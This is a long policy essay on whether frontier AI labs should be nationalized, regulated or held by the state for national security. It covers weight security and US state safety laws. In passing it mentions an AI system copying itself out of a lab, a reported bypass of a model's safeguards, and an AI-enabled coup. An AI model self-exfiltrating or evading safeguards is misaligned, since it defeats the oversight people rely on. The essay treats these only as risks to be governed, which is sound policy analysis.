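Schneier and Nathan Sanders made their most radical proposal in August, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that both companies may never make a lasting profit, because frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, and free competitors are only a few months behind. If investors give up on the two labs, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take them over and split each in two. The research side would become a national laboratory overseen by Congress, which already manages a research portfolio of $200bn. The data centers would operate like an electricity or water utility, with local or regional owners and regulated charges. The public labs would take no money from advertisers, train only on properly licensed data and stop duplicating one another's training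 runs. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs.

Commercial failure triggers this plan. A lab with a decisive lead in some dangerous capability would probably be making a lot of money, so the plan would not apply to it. That matters little to Schneier and Sanders, who regard AGI as a fanciful goal, but it matters to anyone whose main fear is losing control of a very capable system.

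The plan also faces the objection that the labs hold the expertise. Schneier and Sanders would bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service and let anyone dissatisfied leave, so the new laboratories could lose many of the people who made the old ones worth saving. But a public owner need not employ every researcher itself. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, notes that the Department of Energy has a contractor, UT-Battelle, run its Oak Ridge laboratory.

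Ackerman wants AI companies nationalized without waiting for one to go bankrupt. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs cannot be trusted with one. Few people would disagree if the comparison were exact, but most customers use frontier models for ordinary work. A government that owned the labs would also own tools that a large part of the economy uses.

Jennings has since changed his position, but in 2023 he wanted a "Humane AI Commission", run by experts and as apolitical as possible, to take control of the most advanced models. He rejected the alternatives because he thought a pause would mainly benefit China, Congress could not write rules fast enough, and approval systems like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would burden small companies. He modeled his proposal on the Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled American nuclear technology after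 the Second World War. OODA Loop describes that arrangement as federal ownership of infrastructure that private companies operate, and rejects it on the grounds that it slows innovation. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, finds that the analogy between AI and atomic fission breaks down quickly, although he thinks some of the institutions that grew out of the wartime bomb project could be useful for AI.

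Ufberg reports in *What AI nationalization could really look like* that by June 2026 Jennings was recommending FDA-style review for the most powerful models, which the companies would still invent and own. He now wants the labs to lose only their sole authority over release.

### Labs that ask for rules

That brings Jennings close to Anthropic's position. In March, Williams and Freund complained that Anthropic was lobbying for less than its own reasoning called for, since a collective action problem requires rules that bind everyone. In June, Amodei asked for such rules, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory tests and audits and a power to block or reverse a release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply them only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, by companies that earn over $500m a year from AI or spend over $1bn on AI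 research and development.

Some critics suspect that labs asking for regulation are seeking regulatory capture. Amodei's answer, Fortune (2026) reported in August, was that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favor smaller ones. The thresholds support his claim for small start-ups, but they do less for a challenger that spends its first billion on research and then faces the same costs as firms many times its size. Requests for regulation also vary in what they would deliver. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal described the part that would override other laws in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on.

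A lab that asks to be compelled concedes the third premise, whatever its motive. The other four premises also hold up, though the fourth does so only in its narrower form. Together, the five premises make a strong case against giving labs the final say, but they do not show who should have it instead. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accepts the government as a regulator but not as an owner, and cites the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a sign of how officials already use their power over these firms.

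Most of the premises also apply to states. Governments race one another, keep secrets and reverse their policies. A democratic government has a clear advantage on the second premise, but only with its own citizens, and most of the people an American model could harm have no vote in the United States. Jennings wrote in 2023 that the American government was the only body with both the resources and the values to manage AI well. In the same essay, he recalled briefing members of Congress who confused AI with social media, and one who thought it was a fad.

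## The case that state control is the greater danger

Libertarians, free-speech lawyers and several prominent technology investors argue that a state in control of the best AI would be more dangerous than any company. This worries them more than legislators who think AI is a fad. They have several separate reasons, and a strong reason to oppose state ownership may be a weak reason to oppose a safety test.

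Adam Thierer brought most of these reasons together in a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute. Senator Sanders had just proposed his 50% public stake, and officials in the Trump administration had begun talking to the labs about shares. Thierer rejects both ideas and would rather deal with worries about AI through broad taxes or generally applicable rules.

### Discovery and competition

Thierer starts from Hayek's view that the market is a way of finding things out. Officials who co-owned the labs would have to decide which firms deserve support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses to accept. Thierer points out that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms. An official choosing a national champion then would probably have passed them over. Thierer expects state ownership to end in a regulated monopoly like those American regulators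 long protected in communications, where he says markets stagnated. He adds that the United States would weaken itself by copying the central direction that authoritarian rivals favor.

The strength of Thierer's objection depends on what powers the state gets with its shares. A state that only collected dividends would not choose anything. But Fortune (2026) describes Sanders's bill as a one-time tax, payable in stock, with the shares going into a public fund that has voting rights and seats on company boards. Sanders also wants the government to be able to block decisions that could harm Americans. Thierer's objection applies directly to that plan, but it is much weaker against a test that every developer must pass, since a test can rule out a dangerous model without picking a winner.

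### Political favors

Thierer's second argument is that firms will work harder to please politicians than customers once officials can decide whether they succeed or fail. Alfred Kahn, who later ran the airline board, explained in 1971 how an agency can come to favor the firms it regulates without bribery. A commission responsible for an industry's services depends on the existing companies to provide them, so it gradually treats their interests as the public's. Outright ownership gives officials more direct influence. Thierer reports that the Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

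Labs may already be adapting to political pressure. According to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), OpenAI proposed in July to give the federal government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6bn, to ease that pressure. Even if everyone involved had good motives, the stake would give the government a financial interest in OpenAI's success. A safety rule that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the government more than $4bn, while a rule that held back OpenAI's rivals could raise the value of its stake. Unlike the argument about discovery, the argument about favors therefore counts against even a small non-voting stake.

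### Speech and knowledge

People increasingly learn about the world by asking a model, so whoever sets the model's rules influences what they learn. Thierer argues that government stakes would make decisions about model design and acceptable answers political. He cites how officials treat older media. Brendan Carr, who chairs the federal broadcasting regulator, threatened to revoke stations' licenses because he disliked late-night hosts' jokes and the stations' coverage of the Iran war.

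Thierer also argues against nationalization by quoting Greg Lukianoff, who heads the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. But *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024* mainly warns about regulation. Lukianoff said civil libertarians feared a government monopoly on advanced AI, but he thought it more likely that heavy regulation would produce "a government-empowered oligopoly that privileges a handful of existing players." A few Americans could then decide, in the name of safety, which questions everyone else may ask.

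Lukianoff's deeper argument is that knowledge grows because many people test one another's claims, and if every model gives the same wrong answer, fewer people are likely to notice. In R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China*, Lukianoff and Thierer add that a model trained to avoid forbidden subjects becomes less trustworthy on other subjects too. If they are right, censorship reduces the quality of a country's AI. But private labs also train models to refuse or soften answers, so the argument supports having many developers more than it supports having private ones.

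David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI and crypto czar, made the case most starkly in a post on X on 5 June 2026. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that he told conservatives to fear a central government AI even more than a central bank's digital currency. Such a system, he wrote, "won't just moderate posts; it will curate reality." He warned that it could rewrite history, conduct mass surveillance of Americans and make public benefits depend on approved behavior. He saw no point in beating China in AI only to end up with a Chinese-style social credit system, which rewards and punishes citizens for their conduct. He blamed the labs' chief executives for the popularity of Sanders's bill, saying they had frightened the public about AI without explaining its benefits.

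Sacks had served in the government whose reach he was warning about. By Thierer's count, that government took stakes in a dozen companies in about a year, and within hours of the post Trump said he would discuss a "partnership" with the labs. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) lists Sacks in July as still co-chairing the president's council of science advisers, and notes that his firm, Craft Ventures, has invested in AI and defense companies. He therefore has a financial interest in keeping the state out. None of this refutes him, and here he was contradicting his former boss. His prediction that officials would turn AI against conservatives also suggests a good general test, which is that a government should not acquire a power over AI that it would dread its opponents inheriting.

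Techdirt accuses other investors of applying that test selectively. It argues that they attacked President Biden's mild guidelines for AI but did not complain when Trump asked for a share of the companies. One of them, Marc Andreessen, accepted a seat on a Pentagon policy board.

### Force and exit

Libertarians see a basic difference between a company, which can close the account of a customer it dislikes, and a state, which can arrest people. AI could widen this difference by making a government less dependent on the people who staff its police, prisons and army. Mass surveillance used to require huge numbers of informers and clerks, some of whom were lazy or sympathetic to the people they watched. A government could instead use an AI model to read every message, without either of those weaknesses.

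Even a rule against dangerous AI might require surveillance to enforce. The investor Peter Thiel told the Hoover Institution in October 2024 that stopping everyone from programming AI would mean monitoring "every keystroke everywhere." That is true of a ban on software anybody can write at home, but less true of rules for frontier labs, which train their models in large data centers that inspectors can find and visit.

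People can also leave a company more easily than a state. A customer can switch to another lab in minutes, an engineer can resign and an investor can sell. A citizen who wants to escape a government has to give up a home and a job and find another country that will admit them. The possibility of leaving also protects those who stay, because the company has to give them reasons not to go. When the June export order took Fable 5 offline, its users could still switch to OpenAI or Google. If one agency had controlled all the labs, they would have had no alternative.

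Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, adds that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" against it. Thiel imagines what its tax rates would be and compares it to an East Germany that no one could leave.

However, the freedom to switch AI providers does little for bystanders. If criminals use a frontier model to attack a hospital, its patients cannot protect themselves by switching to another model. Patients who are citizens of the democracy that governs the lab can at least vote.

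### The cost of delay

Accelerationists also argue that technology should advance as fast as possible and that slowing it is itself a serious harm. Andreessen, who co-founded the investment firm a16z, made this case in two essays in 2023. The first, *Why AI Will Save the World*, appeared in June and claimed that AI can improve everything people care about and that the free market should decide its future. Andreessen and Casado (2023) discuss these claims in the accompanying podcast, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October, Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will cost lives and that deaths a blocked AI would have prevented are a form of murder.

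Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who once worked on quantum computing at Google, helped start the movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. He argues from thermodynamics that living things and economies persist by capturing energy and using it to grow. Intelligence helps them capture more, so he wants people to speed up the process. He opposes central control because he expects many competing systems to adapt better than one steered by a single authority. But even if he is right about the physics of what tends to grow, that doesn't show the growth is good for people.

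Andreessen's argument depends on how much a delay would reduce the chance of human extinction, not on the physics. A rough calculation shows why. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a rule delays a model by one year, and the model would have prevented 5% of those deaths (an invented figure). Then 3 million people would die because of the delay. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 3 million divided by 8 billion, or about 0.04 percentage points. Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction above 10%, could easily accept the delay. Someone who thinks the chance is practically zero would reject it, because they would expect almost no benefit in return for 3 million deaths.

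The threshold falls much further if future generations count. Huemer (2020), setting out a "case for tyranny," supposes that the population stays at 8 billion for a million years and that each person lives for 80 years. That makes 100 trillion lives, so even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. On the same assumptions, the year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by just 3 in 100 million.

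Accelerationists have two main replies. One is that a cautious official may keep extending the delay. Andreessen makes the other in the June essay, where he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, since a machine is not alive and has no wants. But an AI system without wants could still cause a disaster by competently pursuing a badly chosen goal or by obeying a murderous user.

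Thiel's version of the argument does not depend on the risk being small. He grants that the new technologies are dangerous but thinks it "even more dangerous not to do them." Without growth, he argues, people can gain only at one another's expense, and politics becomes nastier and more autocratic. This is a serious objection to a permanent halt, but delaying one company's model by a year would not end economic growth.

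### A regime without rivals

The strongest argument against global control comes from the economist Bryan Caplan. In his chapter "The totalitarian threat," in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last. These regimes tried to remake human behavior by force and killed over 100 million civilians. Caplan rejects the explanation that they collapsed because they worked badly. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions starved, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Nazi Germany fell only because other countries defeated it.

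Caplan argues that succession was the weak point of the Soviet and Chinese systems. Khrushchev, Gorbachev and Deng Xiaoping were less willing than their predecessors to sacrifice lives and wealth for the system. He thinks leaders softened mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could hide that by sealing its borders, as North Korea does, but it would then stop learning from other countries and fall behind until a rival could overthrow it at little risk.

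A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Its future leaders would have no better country to compare it with, and it could stagnate safely because nobody would overtake it. Caplan considers a world divided among a few totalitarian states almost as bad. He therefore regards any movement toward world government as the great political danger.

Caplan worries about any technology that solves the problem of succession. The main threat to these regimes came from secret doubters inside the ruling party, so better surveillance of the public would change little, but brain scans or genetic tests might one day expose the doubters. Caplan was not writing about AI, but a model that had read everything a candidate for office ever wrote might also expose them. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* calls permanent domination "a tall order" that no past regime came close to achieving,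 but sees some chance that advanced AI and other new technologies will soon make it possible for a powerful state.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand, a figure he repeated on the blog Econlib (2008). He admitted that this involved guesswork. With Huemer's figures for population and lifespan, a thousand years contains 100 billion lives, so a 5% chance means an expected 5 billion people living under such a regime. Anyone who restricts AI for the sake of future generations has to count those people too.

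Caplan also thinks that totalitarian rule makes other disasters more likely, because nobody dares to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. In a state AI lab with that culture, an engineer who saw a model behaving strangely might keep quiet, and the country would have given up freedom without becoming safer. Yet Caplan concedes that Stalin built nuclear weapons with amazing speed by making them his top priority. A state that gave AI the same priority could build a very powerful system quickly.

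A reader's comment on an earlier Econlib post (2005) identifies a gap in the argument: would-be despots usually justify their powers by pointing to a foreign enemy, and a world government would have none. Caplan himself cites George Orwell's view that external enemies help such regimes sustain their fervor. The absence of rivals might therefore weaken a world tyranny in one way while protecting it in others. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) answers libertarians more directly, saying that government has risks but "there are also risks of anarchy."

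### Fear as the route to power

Caplan suggested that exaggerated fears of doomsday might become the excuse for a world government. Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, has built a theory around that possibility. He expresses it in terms of the Antichrist, the final world tyrant of Christian prophecy. In the Hoover Institution interview, he discussed two novels from the early 1900s in which such a tyrant takes over the world with little more than hypnotic speeches. Thiel calls this a plot hole and thinks the atomic bomb filled it, because since 1945 a ruler could win absolute power by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising "peace and safety."

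Thiel sees that pattern in current proposals. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* reports that he said on Joe Rogan's podcast that global governance of computing power sounded "even worse" to him than the AI danger it was meant to prevent. He says people should worry about both catastrophe and the one-world state, but far more about the one-world state, because nobody else worries about it.

That last step is weak because people's neglect of a danger does not show that it is large, though it may make extra attention to the danger especially useful. Thiel's mechanism also has only limited historical support. A 1946 film shown during the interview presented Americans with a choice between one world and none. They were frightened, with good reason, but neither outcome followed.

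Critics focus on Thiel's interests. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks like the people who want to regulate Thiel, and that nobody can discuss a rule in good faith with opponents who think its supporters are unwittingly helping the Antichrist. Lichtenberg attributes this depiction of the Antichrist to *The Pope and the Antichrist*, an essay that Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe in First Things. But the essay is about Pope Benedict XVI and his rival Hans Küng. It mentions AI only once, in a list of things that young people fear, and Thiel makes his case against AI rules in the interviews instead.

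Caplan's and Thiel's arguments are strongest against a world state with its own police. An agreement that only let inspectors into data centers would leave every rival government and army in place, so their arguments apply to it only if such agreements tend to grow into a world state.

### If the monopolist is a company

Much of this case assumes that the alternative to the state is a competitive market. Thierer calls American AI one of the most vibrantly competitive sectors in history. Even Schneier and Sanders accept that free competitors are close behind. But if two or three labs pulled far ahead, customers would have few alternatives, and a handful of executives would decide what most people could ask AI.

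Lukianoff argued against letting OpenAI or a few others dominate because existing models have biases and, without competitors, could create a mass of supposed facts that nobody can trust. Andreessen likewise wanted start-ups and freely available models to compete with the large labs, and opposed any government-protected cartel. Both would break up a monopoly by letting others in, which works as long as government rules are the main barrier to entry. If the main barrier is instead the cost of training a frontier model, the state has to enforce competition law.

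The case is weakest on a private seizure of power. None of Thierer's arguments addresses a company that uses its own AI to escape the law or take over a government. The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* quotes an interview in which the columnist Ross Douthat raised the problem with Thiel. Douthat suggested that a tyrant who rose by exploiting fear of technology might use the tools that Thiel's companies build. Thiel replied that he did not think he was doing that.

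A better libertarian answer is that a company has no army, so it would have to capture a state or become one, and then every argument against state control would apply to it. But that answer relies on a government that is well informed enough to notice the attempt in time and strong enough to stop it. It supports keeping AI out of state ownership, but it also gives the state a reason to inspect the labs.

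### If the risk is large

Some of these writers assume that the danger is modest. In *The government has no business in AI*, the economist Jeremy Nighohossian argues that AI is not a special case, so the government should no more develop its own AI than it should build a cellphone. That follows only if the worst an AI can do resembles the worst a cellphone can do. In 2008, long before any frontier model existed, Caplan wrote that AI and the book's other catastrophes, apart from nuclear war, were not clearly a greater threat to his readers' lives than flying.

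The arguments from discovery and delay are much weaker if a single release could kill millions. The arguments from force and permanence can hold even then, provided that a government would not reduce the risk by much. If officials took over the labs and ran the same race in secret, they would increase the danger of tyranny without removing the danger of an accident.

Lukianoff goes further and says that decentralized development offers a better chance against "even Skynet or Big Brother," the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films and Orwell's all-seeing ruler. Having many independent developers would plausibly hinder Big Brother, but each additional developer also adds to the chance that someone builds Skynet.

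## The national-security case for state custody

Some people who admire private enterprise still want the state to hold frontier AI, however well the labs behave, because they expect the technology to decide wars. They argue that only a state may lawfully command such force, that only a state can keep model weights from foreign spies, and that no supplier should have a veto over national defense.

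### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page monograph he self-published in June 2024. Fortune (2025) reports that it made him widely known almost overnight. He has since built a $1.5bn AI hedge fund, so he gains if investors share his expectations. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he writes that he would almost never favor heavy government involvement in industry, and that he held the same view about AGI until he joined a lab.

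His main claim is that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected that as AI advanced, a frightening demonstration, such as a model hacking critical systems by itself, would alarm Washington. Around 2026 or 2027, officials would ask whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The leading labs would then merge, more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the labs might end up dealing with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. That would be an extreme form of soft nationalization, though he did not rule out hard nationalization.

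Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed something similar. MeriTalk reported that the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's annual report was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* adds that leading AI companies would receive long-term contracts and funding. The plan therefore relied on private labs, despite its name.

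In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the monograph with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of its forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but most of its political forecasts had not come true. The table adds later events and an espionage forecast that Axios highlighted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

| Forecast of June 2024 | Due | Position by December 2026 |
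|---|---|---|
| AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025–26 | Happened |
| A frightening demonstration, perhaps of hacking | Before the project begins | Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its hacking ability |
| Key AGI breakthroughs leak to the Chinese Communist Party | Mid-2026 | Chinese firms copied American models' abilities on a large scale; no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025 |
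| Alarm in Washington | 2026–27 | The government restricted two labs' models in mid-2026 |
| Labs merge; Congress provides trillions | 2027–28 | Neither |

Aschenbrenner thought the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs would probably help trigger the project. Officials instead acted because of what the models could do and a reported way around one model's safeguards. They also found that they could restrict a lab's customers, which was cheaper than the method he foresaw because it did not require merging labs or paying for anything.

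### Who may command decisive force

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. If he is right, a chief executive who controlled superintelligence would hold something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He notes that private companies help make components for nuclear weapons, but the law never lets them possess a finished one. He finds it quite plausible that the head of a lab could overthrow the government, and the coup would not need the employees' help because AI would have replaced most of them.

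He trusts the state more because people have tested its restraints for centuries. Courts can overrule a president, and generals can refuse an illegal order. The special governance structures of AI labs, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested." He apparently means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had him back within days.

But his point about the employees applies to the army too. A general's refusal to follow an illegal order matters because a president needs soldiers to carry it out, and a president with an automated army would need fewer. The long record of constitutional government is therefore weaker evidence about a state with superintelligence than about past states. Aschenbrenner wants the Senate to confirm the project's key officials, which would help, but he admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would operate.

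The case for state custody also depends on being able to tell when a model has become a weapon. The Cairo Review suggests that labs have already conceded that some models are not ordinary products by withholding them as too dangerous for general release. This concession shows that somebody must control access, but not that it should be a government, and it covers only the models that labs withhold.

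### A supplier's veto

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the narrower question of whether a vendor may rule out a military use that the law allows. The Cairo Review treats this as a question of sovereignty and expects the state's position to harden as the state comes to depend on the models. In September 2026 a divided federal appeals court accepted that a supplier's ability to influence its models could be a security risk.

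The concern is reasonable, because an army that plans its air defense around a model cannot risk the supplier withdrawing it during an attack. But a contract could guarantee continued service, and the government could keep a copy of the weights on its own servers. It could also buy from another lab, as long as several labs are close to the frontier. These remedies give the state dependable use of a model without control over how the lab trains the next one or whether the public can buy it.

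Supporters of the Pentagon's position can reply that elected officials, not companies, should decide how a democracy uses force. But where Congress has set no limits, a supplier's refusal may be the only limit. One of Anthropic's two refusals concerned mass surveillance of Americans, which David Sacks also fears from a government AI.

### Guarding the weights

Aschenbrenner writes that security alone, in some sense, makes a government project necessary. If China can steal a model, it can run the model without the safeguards the American lab added, and the lab's caution will have achieved very little.

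The usual measure of this danger comes from RAND (2024), which interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. The methods include bribery, hidden flaws in software, a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, and an armed break-in. Strong protection against one method does not make up for weak protection against another. RAND defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

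| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. The experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would stop everybody, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major power.

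The labs have improved since then but remain far from SL5. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that no company met SL3. By spring 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier labs broadly at that level, though it also described how unauthorized users had reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day of its limited release. The latest assessment comes from security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic that the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) says they were below it. On either account, a competent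 foreign intelligence service could probably get in. Even a small Indian security firm, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI in September with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026).

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what the highest security level would involve. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1bn. The lab would keep the weights of its best models in enclosures inside a network with no outside connection, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the only cable out carries one megabyte a second (both figures are invented). A thief who controlled every computer inside would still need about 23 days of uninterrupted transmission to copy them.

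Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to this draft, which is meant to let labs reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Much of the work it describes is engineering that a company could pay for. Vetting staff is harder because a company cannot investigate an employee as thoroughly as a government can, and the draft leaves open whether private checks would ever be enough.

All this supports state help more strongly than state custody. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) agree that no single company can handle hostile states. They want the government to share classified warnings with labs, adapt its vetting methods, and help pay for protection that makes no commercial sense, while the labs stay private. Several of them disclose that they work for a company that sells security services to labs and could profit from such a program. A government takeover would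 not guarantee security, since thieves have also taken secrets from American intelligence agencies.

A guarded building also would not stop the copying that American officials have documented. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of sending American models millions of requests and training their own models on the answers. This method does not require stealing weights. The owner can make it harder by screening customers, but only a model with no outside users is entirely safe from it. Research ideas also leak more easily than weights, according to a later RAND report, because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

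The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because the most capable intruders usually go unnoticed for years, which makes it hard to know how much has already been stolen.

### What military custody would change

Secrecy strict enough to keep out spies would also prevent university researchers from probing the project's models, and an engineer who saw something alarming could not lawfully tell a journalist. Supporters answer that openness about safety does little good if a rival steals the model. They can add that, as Thiergart and colleagues note, defenses against spies largely overlap with defenses against an AI system that tries to copy itself out of the lab. But these defenses do not help anyone notice that a model is faulty. Aschenbrenner himself imagines leaders who must decide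 whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous safety tests, just as intelligence arrives that China has stolen the weights. In a secret project, the people who make that decision would be the ones most afraid of losing the race. An inspector from outside their chain of command would need access to the test results and the power to stop the run.

State custody could also make AI development more military. A lab with millions of customers has reasons to work on medicine, education and office software, but it would work on what the government wanted if the government were its only customer. Aschenbrenner accepts this for a time and expects private firms to develop civilian uses once the danger has passed, much as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. But the officials running the project would decide when the danger had passed, and their budget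 and influence would depend on keeping the project going.

He says the first priority would be defense, for example against drone swarms and superhuman hackers. In computer security, the same discovery can be used for defense or attack. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software can tell the manufacturer, which makes everyone safer, or keep quiet and use it to break into an enemy's network. The National Security Agency, which reportedly used Mythos against Chinese networks, is responsible for both attack and defense. Giving the defensive work to an agency that does not carry out attacks would reduce the temptation to keep flaws secret. Military control would not end safety research, because no commander wants a weapon that disobeys. But it would favor research into obedience, and an obedient model can still do terrible things when ordered to.

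The Cairo Review argues that the more firmly Washington treats AI as a decisive weapon, the more reason Beijing has to regard American labs as part of a military program and to bring its own labs closer to the state. Aschenbrenner expects China to launch a formidable effort in any case. How much an American project would add to that effort depends on what China is doing now, and accounts differ. The economist Sebastien Laye writes in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) that the Chinese government directly oversees research. The Cairo Review describes private and semi-private firms that compete fiercely under state guidance, with a policy of spreading AI through the whole economy. If the Cairo Review's account is closer to the truth, an American crash program meant to win a race with China could start that race.

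Researchers might also refuse to join. The secure project Aschenbrenner describes would involve extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, and many people at the labs are foreign nationals. Laye reports on a workshop of six professional forecasters and five policy experts who doubted that the government could run such a project directly, largely because the talent is in private companies. He would rather copy the partnership that produced Covid vaccines, in which the government set goals and supplied money while companies did much of the work. Aschenbrenner responds partly by appealing to duty. A more practical answer is that if a single project had most of the advanced chips, ambitious researchers would have few better places to go.

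### Public ownership and treaties

The national-security and democratic cases can both lead to a demand for public ownership, but they have different aims. Senator Sanders's public fund is meant to share wealth and influence, and it would not prevent Chinese espionage. Aschenbrenner, who wants the government in charge whichever party holds office, might be satisfied with a classified contract that left shareholders rich without informing voters, but democratic critics such as the AI Now Institute would strongly object to it.

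People who hold the national-security view also have reasons to distrust an international regime. If a lead of a few months could decide a war, a treaty that set the same limit for everyone would take away the leading country's advantage. Inspectors are a security risk too, because while confirming what a data center is doing, they may learn how it does it.

Aschenbrenner is open to an international agreement, but he wants a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence first. The coalition would then offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to attack them with it. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on how they use AI. The offer would be much harder for Beijing to accept than for Washington to make, because China would have to accept permanent second place. Rivals would give up less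 under other versions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that labs seek help from their own country's intelligence agencies, alongside AI counterparts of the international nuclear inspectorate and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Someone who worries mainly about theft could accept that combination if inspectors could verify a rival's compliance without taking its secrets.

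## Proposals to divide custody between firms and states

A government can take some of the six powers of custody and leave the rest with a company, or it can share them with other governments. Four designs divide custody in these ways. Three American states have enacted one, under which private labs keep their models but must obey safety laws. Of the other three, one would give the public shares in the labs, another would open a lab to investors and governments around the world, and the last would have a group of democracies own the leading project together.

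### Private labs under binding rules

California's SB 53 came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500m. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to BillTrack50's summary. Employees must be able to report dangers to them anonymously.

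New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold but allows only 72 hours for an incident report, with fines of up to $1m for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, also sets a 72-hour deadline. Labs must also regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). This requirement partly addresses the complaint that tests of public products miss dangers inside the labs.

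Illinois went furthest by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley describes this as a move from disclosure to verification (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The duties to report to the state and protect whistleblowers begin in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

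None of the three laws lets officials approve a release or halt a training run. The lab decides both, and its investors keep the profits. The fines are also small, since $1m is only 0.001% of the $100bn that the lab in the earlier hypothetical example gained by releasing a model before its rivals. A lab that obeys will do so mainly because it fears bad publicity, lawsuits or the loss of customers.

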